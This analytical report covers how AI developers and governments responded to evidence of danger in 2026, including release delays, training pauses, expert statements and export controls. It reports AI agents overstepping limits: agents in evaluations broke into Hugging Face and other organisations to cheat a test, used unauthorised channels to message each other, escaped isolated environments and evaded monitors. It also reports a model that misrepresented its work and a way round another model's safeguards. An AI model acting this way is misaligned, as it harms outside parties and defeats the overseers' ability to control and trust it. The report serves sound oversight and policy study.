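The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the best evidence that a test result changed a decision. OpenAI planned to release the model in October, found specific faults, and then did not release it. The plan is good evidence of D₀, what the company would have done if the tests had found nothing. OpenAI also seems to have given something up by holding the model back, because it was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks.

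The main alternative explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Businesses don't want to pay for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. OpenAI would have had a reason to fix those faults even if it cared only about its customers, and it could sell GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime.

The decision about GPT-6 Astra gives this explanation some support. The model's Critical cyber capability was arguably a much greater danger to the public than the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also made the model more useful to anyone allowed to use it, and OpenAI released the model with restrictions. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra made that model less useful, and OpenAI held it back. One pair of models can't establish a general rule. There is also a good safety reason to treat the two problems differently, since a developer can restrict access to a dangerous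 skill, while an agent that ignores its limits may ignore the restrictions too.

Both of the strongest decisions were also made for reasons other than the capability thresholds in the companies' policies. The High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Amodei explained the pretraining delay by citing a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set for itself, and he cited no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic delayed training on its own in a close race, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. The weaker written commitment did not prevent restraint, but it left the company to decide when to delay and for how long.

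Delaying pretraining is a stronger form of restraint than delaying a release, but it is less clear that an assessment changed what the company did. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be about to use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's original schedule.

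Some of what Anthropic did during the delay is evidence against that explanation. Scripps News reports that the company was moving technical employees to safety, security and alignment work and setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights. Another commenter argued that if the delay were only a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

A six-week delay slows Anthropic only a little compared with how much it has sped up. If METR's estimate held for all of the company's work, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's safety and security progress by January.

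## Do real incidents make developers slow down?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days later, it released its most capable model yet. After another agent got past its restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training again, this time for 11 days. These incidents slowed at least one developer, but only for a few weeks at a time. They provide evidence in a years-long debate about whether such events make any difference.

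### The argument over warning shots

Some people hoped that a real event would settle questions that forecasts could not. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on LessWrong, thought it would be enough for developers to catch an AI system subverting security measures in a way that made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape, because this would show that the system was both highly capable and clearly misaligned. The contributor didn't claim that developers were likely to catch a system doing this, and expected milder cases to be much less convincing.

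The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected no event to settle the matter. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If three students had acted independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time. Instead, each looked to the others to judge whether there was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

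Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He argues that AI will produce warning signs but no such alarm, and that somebody will always be able to say the latest sign means less than it seems to, so people will go on feeling too uncertain to act.

Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure". If a country is incompetent enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to everybody's bank account, it won't become competent when a hundred million of those numbers leak. A country that could respond well to the leak would not have used such passwords. His essay is about when people will start working on AI safety, not when companies will pause training, but both arguments apply to incidents. If they are right, experts will keep disagreeing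 about what an incident means, and a developer careless enough to have a serious one will probably handle it badly.

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case for how governments respond to disasters. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had urged people in early 2021 to work on government policy towards biological risks. He thought a ban on gain-of-function research, which can involve making pathogens more dangerous to study them, should have been fairly easy to get, because a pandemic had just killed many millions of people and the research had little support beyond public grants and a few enthusiastic scientists. Yet he judged that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected governments to do even worse on AI, because it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the argument that it could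 cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

One pandemic is not much evidence about how governments respond to shocks in general. A commenter on the essay pointed out that governments responded strongly to the 11 September attacks and to the Y2K computer bug, which they dealt with before it could do much harm. The commenter thought the response depends on things like how sudden the harm is, whether it threatens decision-makers personally, and whether they have a way to respond. Another commenter noted that campaigners usually expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so giving up a year or two after the pandemic would be early.

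Soares was also writing about governments, so his argument doesn't rule out a third commenter's suggestion that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any change in policy. That could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. Few people seem to have expected even a change of attitude. A prediction market that one commenter had set up gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

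*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts more specifically that an event changes the minds of people who have already worked out what it would mean, which would make the work done before an incident the most important. Its author describes being alarmed by ChatGPT after spending years thinking about what such a capability would imply. The author adds that several earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

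### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several warning signs before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in an internal service meant for installing software. Agents that were supposed to work alone later used the service to share discoveries. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the service as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

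The leaders who handled the next problem didn't know how significant this was. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took down the service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service by 8 July. It then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

OpenAI had therefore already responded to one incident by making repairs and carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. This differs a little from the smoke experiment, in which everyone could see the smoke, because the people at OpenAI who saw the most worrying behaviour were in a different part of the company from those who decided whether to restart.

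The attack on Hugging Face took place mostly between 10 and 13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They were looking for answers to a difficult hacking test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents continued after finding the correct answer because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had got it.

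Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged anything suspicious. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during evaluations. OpenAI's continuing review found many more cases involving its own models. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. It paused a second time because a research model had limited access to the internet on 20 September, a much smaller incident than the July attack.

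### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI first reacted in July by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which work could resume.

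OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, extended its monitoring and had people try to break in. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

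This was a partial stop, since smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it in its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training.

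The September pause was broader. It covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, and it ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's 23 October account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes new offline environments for training and testing.

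Anthropic initially took a different view. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had cited its own 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It seems to have stopped the activities most like those that had gone wrong and continued its main development.

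These pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, was doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how far OpenAI's pauses would have set it back if they had stopped all its progress. The last column applies this to a model that would otherwise have been able to complete ten-hour tasks.

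| What OpenAI paused | Length | Share of a four-month doubling | Task length reached instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | 14 days | 11% | 9.2 hours |
| Its largest planned run, if the hold began on 20 July | 39 days | 32% | 8.0 hours |
| Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use, September | 11 days | 9% | 9.4 hours |

The real loss was probably smaller, because other research continued and OpenAI could use the time to prepare later runs. But holding up one important run can delay everything that depends on it, and OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

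One cost of the attack, the computing used to investigate it, was small. Experts told Fortune that it was probably between $4 million and $15 million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, running 100,000 GPUs costs $4.8 million a day, so the investigation would have cost about as much as one to three days of a training run on that scale.

OpenAI's long-term plans don't seem to have changed either. In *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter about the pause, OpenAI also announced that it was joining a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

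### How much of the slowdown came from the incident?

In August OpenAI attributed the summer pause to both the July attack and the possibility that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, was at the Critical level. The company had already slowed Astra's development and release on 7 August because of the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A Critical finding would have called for extra safeguards during development even without the attack.

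The immediate shutdown in July was clearly a response to the attack, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs catastrophic risk, because any company would turn off software that it found breaking into other people's computers. The hold on the largest run is better evidence. OpenAI kept that run on hold for more than five weeks after it had traced the attack to its agents, and wanted evidence about the models' behaviour as well as better security. It later said that it had held back this kind of run while it raised its standards for the safety and security of the training environment. The September pause is also easier to attribute to an incident, since it began on the day of the escape and stopped work well beyond the run in which the escape had happened.

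### Were the pessimists right?

Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would continue held up well. In August, two companies whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems reached different conclusions about whether to pause frontier training. People could also still disagree about the attack on Hugging Face because it only partly matched the event the LessWrong contributor had described. The agents were highly capable and knowingly broke rules. One reasoned that using stolen access for the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. But they were cheating on a test, which is less frightening than an AI system trying to escape human control for its own purposes.

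But he overestimated how hard it would be to say openly that something was wrong. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. The 7% estimate also looks low now. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers have since asked for the ability to slow AI development, though many may have been worried before July.

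The law of continued failure fits some of OpenAI's record. Before the attack, a warning from May had failed to reach the right people, and the July repairs had lasted less than a day. But OpenAI improved more after the attack than one would expect from the law. It set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. When the next agent got out in September, the company stopped far more than it had after the outage in early July.

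But the repairs were incomplete. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening the barriers around its agents, yet the agents it set to test its defences during the September pause escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Testing Soares's prediction about governments requires different evidence, because the inquiries that followed the attack don't by themselves slow anyone down. The commenter who thought companies might slow down on their own was partly right, since OpenAI paused training twice. But those pauses total 25 days, and the commenter hoped for a couple of years.

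### What made some incidents count for more

The July attack harmed outsiders, and one of them, Hugging Face, disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have treated the attack as a private engineering problem for long. Earlier escapes inside OpenAI's own network had stayed private and led only to repairs. Anthropic's breaches also harmed outsiders, but Anthropic found them itself, and its response was narrower than OpenAI's. The comparison suggests that disclosure by a victim adds pressure, but it doesn't establish this, because the two companies also differed in how large their incidents were and how confident they were in their safeguards.

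The broadest pause, in September, followed an escape with no reported victim, so it didn't depend on a victim's disclosure. By then OpenAI was under investigation and had found that its agents had accessed government websites. A minor incident may have been enough to prompt the pause because it was the latest in a series. Unauthorised access to a computer can also be a crime, whatever the motive, so an incident like this brings legal risks that a worrying test score does not. Those risks give a company a reason to stop even if its leaders think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

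Having a clear cause also helped. OpenAI had records of the agents' messages and reasoning, so it could rule out an outside hacker and reconstruct the attack step by step. METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the missed signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

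A company that knows what caused an incident can end a pause sooner, because it knows what to repair. OpenAI found that its agents had run without many of the protections it gives customers. When it added the standard ChatGPT instructions and software in later tests, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If missing safeguards were the main problem, the company could reasonably restart once it had installed them.

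The same investigation found a cause in training that is harder to fix. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. They also sent each other more unauthorised messages as the run went on. This suggests that OpenAI's training methods were producing the behaviour, and that a stronger barrier would contain such a model without changing how it tends to behave.

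OpenAI worked on this problem too. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, tried to attack them in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed the test around the earlier incident, so a perfect score doesn't show how Astra would behave in a different kind of incident. OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble this one.

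Treating the incidents as security failures probably made the pauses easier to accept. Engineers could work through a list of repairs, executives could expect training to resume, and nobody had to decide that the company was building its models too fast. It also meant that the pauses ended when the repairs did. The new monitoring, with its 20% computing overhead, is a longer-lasting burden. OpenAI's largest run had been going again for just over three weeks when the research model got out in September. The company responded by cutting its training environments off from the internet, testing them and restarting.

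## Does agreement among experts change decisions?

A developer can dismiss one alarmed researcher more easily than it can dismiss most of a field. By late 2026, Nobel laureates, company founders and more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had signed warnings about AI. The signatories agree that the danger is serious and that governments should prepare to slow development if necessary. But experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. There is also little sign that any joint statement has made a developer stop something it would otherwise have done. Experiments on climate change suggest a possible reason. People who learn that scientists agree change their view of what scientists think much more than their view of what governments should do.

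### Agreement on a rule, but not on when it applies

Experts agree most on conditional proposals. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question didn't define "sufficiently dangerous", so two experts could both say yes and still disagree about whether any existing model warrants a pause.

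Forecasts show how much room there is for such disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 survey, which defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this agreement comes by 2039, a 50% chance that it comes before 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065.

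Those 26 years represent a typical expert's own uncertainty, and the experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the variation in the panel's forecasts. The wording adds a complication because the question is about what the panel will agree on. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it presented a question of this kind.

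Experts who expect AI to be enormously important also don't necessarily expect a disaster. On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but 57.5% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so an official who wanted to ignore those warnings could cite the panel.

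The panel may underestimate how fast AI is progressing, though. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

Experts' disagreement about dates resembles the doubt about where the threshold lay, which broke down cooperation in the climate games.

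### Eight weeks of argument

Experts might agree more if they spent longer on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of this idea. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

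Both groups were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's estimate about 170 times as high.

Even this small change was only partly due to persuasion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A forecast of danger partly depends on whether the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger, so experts may sound less alarmed when warnings seem to be working.

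Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The worried group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

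The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

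How much this gap should affect a decision depends on the stakes. In the simple race discussed earlier, where mutual restraint is completely safe, a 20% chance of catastrophe from racing makes restraint stable for anyone who considers catastrophe more than four times as bad as winning is good. If the chance is 0.12%, catastrophe has to be more than 830 times as bad. This is only an illustration, because the participants were estimating the total risk this century rather than the risk from racing. But it suggests that someone who cares about all of humanity's future could accept the sceptics' figure and still want restraint, while a company that mainly weighs profits against its own ruin probably wouldn't.

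One sceptic, comparing a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, similarly wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". On that view, governments don't need to wait for experts to agree on a number.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts respond to argument. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more than theory. Both this project and the 2026 panel survey ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither shows whether that event reduced the disagreement.

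### What developers did after the statements

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

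In May 2023, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it asked for no restrictions. They may have had good reasons to think the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that March was a bad idea, but signing the May statement did not commit them to limiting their work.

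The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but frontier developers carried on. Under such a ban, disagreement among experts would prevent development instead of excusing it. Given how far apart the forecasters were after eight weeks, the ban could last a very long time.

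The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, is a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, not a petition. It is useful to decision-makers because it shows what a wide range of specialists accept. It came out in February, the same month Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The report didn't prevent that change, though there is no reason to think it caused it.

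The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories in early August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

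The request was modest, and an employer can easily support a letter like that without changing anything now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories wanted the ability to brake, not a pause, and agreed on little else. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. In its endorsement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI said it expected the world to need to slow down "at some point in the future".

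OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer, but the pause began before the letter appeared, and Altman said the breach had forced it. The incidents even prompted some of the political support for the letter. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, quotes the congressman as saying that he supported the letter because models breaking out and hacking real organisations had made the need for mandatory rules clear.

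In September, more than 20 researchers made a more detailed case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They warn that AI systems could soon do most AI research and compress years of progress into months. The group includes Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Much depends on a quantity called r, which compares the growth of the automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But they describe the data as limited, and they say the evidence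 is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this.

The group therefore agrees that governments should prepare for something that may not happen. It recommends that they develop ways to pause particular research projects and consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. Olson (2026) reported on the paper on 28 September in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*. Three days later, OpenAI resumed its frontier training. Resuming didn't contradict anything Pachocki had signed, but it shows that a chief scientist's signature commits a company to very little.

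Chan and colleagues also suggested placing independent auditors inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. This is a real change in policy, but the agreement predates the paper's publication.

Joint statements might still help in ways that wouldn't show up in a list of decisions. A letter signed by employees of several rival companies could work a little like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, because each company learns that people at the others are worried too. In a stag hunt, that could make mutual restraint easier. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players made generous pledges and didn't keep them, and a letter commits a company to even less.

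### What people do when they learn that experts agree

The best experimental evidence comes from research on climate change. Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online and divided them into three groups. The first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second read this and also that 88% of experts agree it is a crisis. The third, a control group, read neither.

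The table shows the effect of the 97% message. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers. The last column converts d to a percentile, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A value of 50% would mean no effect.

| What people were asked about | Effect (d) | Share of the control group that the average reader of the message would exceed |
|---|---|---|
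| How many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Whether humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Whether climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| How worried they are | 0.05 | 52% |
| Whether they support public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect of these messages gets smaller as questions move from what scientists think towards what anyone should do. There is slightly more evidence for no effect on support for public action than for an effect. Two earlier reviews of many experiments found similar results. One of them also found no effect on support for action, although some American studies had found one.

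Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to worry or support. Geiger and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough, since earlier research found that even a little apparent dissent weakens such a message. Experts agree much less about the size of the risk from AI, and famous dissenters are easy to find. Yann LeCun, who is often called a "godfather of AI" along with Hinton and Bengio, is one, and he took no part in the September paper.

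In the experiment, people who trusted climate scientists less and people on the political right corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did, because they had started further from the truth. They accepted that the experts agreed, but this did little to change which policies they wanted, so distrust wasn't the main obstacle.

The results may not apply to the people who make decisions about AI. Participants read one short message, and they already thought on average that about 85% of scientists agreed, so it could not surprise them much. They were also younger and more educated than the general public. A chief executive hears experts' views repeatedly, often from friends and colleagues, and can act on them directly. The adversarial collaboration suggests that the source matters, because one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds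 about AI was whether their peers did. A warning from a company's own researchers might therefore persuade its leaders when a warning from outside would not.

### When the experts work for the company

Unlike outside experts, employees can report what they have seen inside the company, and they can refuse to work or leave. A company can ignore a professor's petition with little consequence, but it needs skilled staff to train a frontier model.

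The July letter's signatories made little use of this power. They asked the government for help, with OpenAI's support, and didn't threaten to stop work. Even by the August count, they were only about 5% of the workforce, based on thezvi's estimate of its size.

Even signing seemed risky to some. A copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. They had reason to be careful, since thirteen former OpenAI employees had earlier accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Anonymous signatures add to the count, but employers can't tell from them whose work they might lose.

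The dispute over military use of AI earlier in 2026 is a better test, because staff were asking their own employers to refuse something. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged the two companies to resist pressure to loosen their limits on military use. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI still made its deal with the Defense Department, though the letter may have influenced the terms.

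If the most worried researchers resign, those who stay are less likely to object to the next risky decision, so some worried experts choose to work with a developer. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

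Employees may also have less power in future. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They warn that automating government work could let someone seize power with fewer people's cooperation. Similarly, the more research an AI company's models can do, the less the company loses when researchers walk out. Employees who plan to refuse dangerous work therefore have more influence if they do it early.

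## How have governments responded to evidence of danger from AI?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government help. By late 2026, governments had mostly responded to evidence of danger by collecting information and getting companies to promise better controls. The United States once forced a developer to withdraw two models overnight, but it lifted the restriction 18 days later. None of the American measures described here limited the capability of the models that companies could train.

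### Four kinds of response

A government can gather information, for example by testing models or demanding documents. It can require companies to report incidents or let outsiders audit their safeguards. It can restrict release by controlling who may use a finished model. Or it can limit development by controlling what companies train, or how they use unreleased models in their own research. Only limits on development reduce a danger that arises inside the company before release.

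| Measure in 2026 | Kind of response | Finding cited as the reason | Role of rivalry with other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on testing, June | Gathers information, voluntarily | Advanced cyber capabilities in general | A reason to avoid burdensome rules |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June | Restricts release | A reported way round one model's safeguards | A reason to act |
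| White House accord, September | Asks for audits, voluntarily | None named | A reason to avoid new guardrails |
| US-China dialogue, September | Gathers information | Shared risks in general | Limits what the two sides will agree |
| Federal Trade Commission demands, October | Gathers information, compulsorily | Safety incidents at AI companies | Not cited |
| US task force's notice to AI companies, October | Demands incident reports | Visa applications submitted by an AI model | A reason not to hold developers back |

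### Testing with the developer's consent

On 2 June, President Trump signed the main American order on AI testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI.

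Industry seems to have had some influence on the executive order's terms. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

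In August, the leading companies agreed to a more detailed framework that the administration doesn't plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the talks said officials had not clearly defined those capabilities or risks. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall these models after release.

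During the review, companies would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it, which comes close to limiting development. This could slow their research a little, much like Anthropic's own 14-day rule, but a company can avoid the delay by not submitting the model.

Outsiders can't tell whether these tests have changed any decision, because they don't know what result would alarm the government. ChinaTalk considered the system compulsory in effect. The order's text seems to contradict this, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed developers that it could act against a model without their consent.

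### The models that the United States forced offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

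According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. The case is unusually good evidence that a specific finding led a government to restrict AI, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public and planned to keep selling it. Without the warning, the model would almost certainly have stayed available.

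Anthropic thought the finding was far too minor to justify the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter had given no details. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed were behind the decision, and concluded that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

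Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. But if Anthropic was right, the order did little to reduce the danger, because people could get the same help from its competitors. A government can therefore pass the counterfactual test and still fail at the last of the four steps from danger to restraint.

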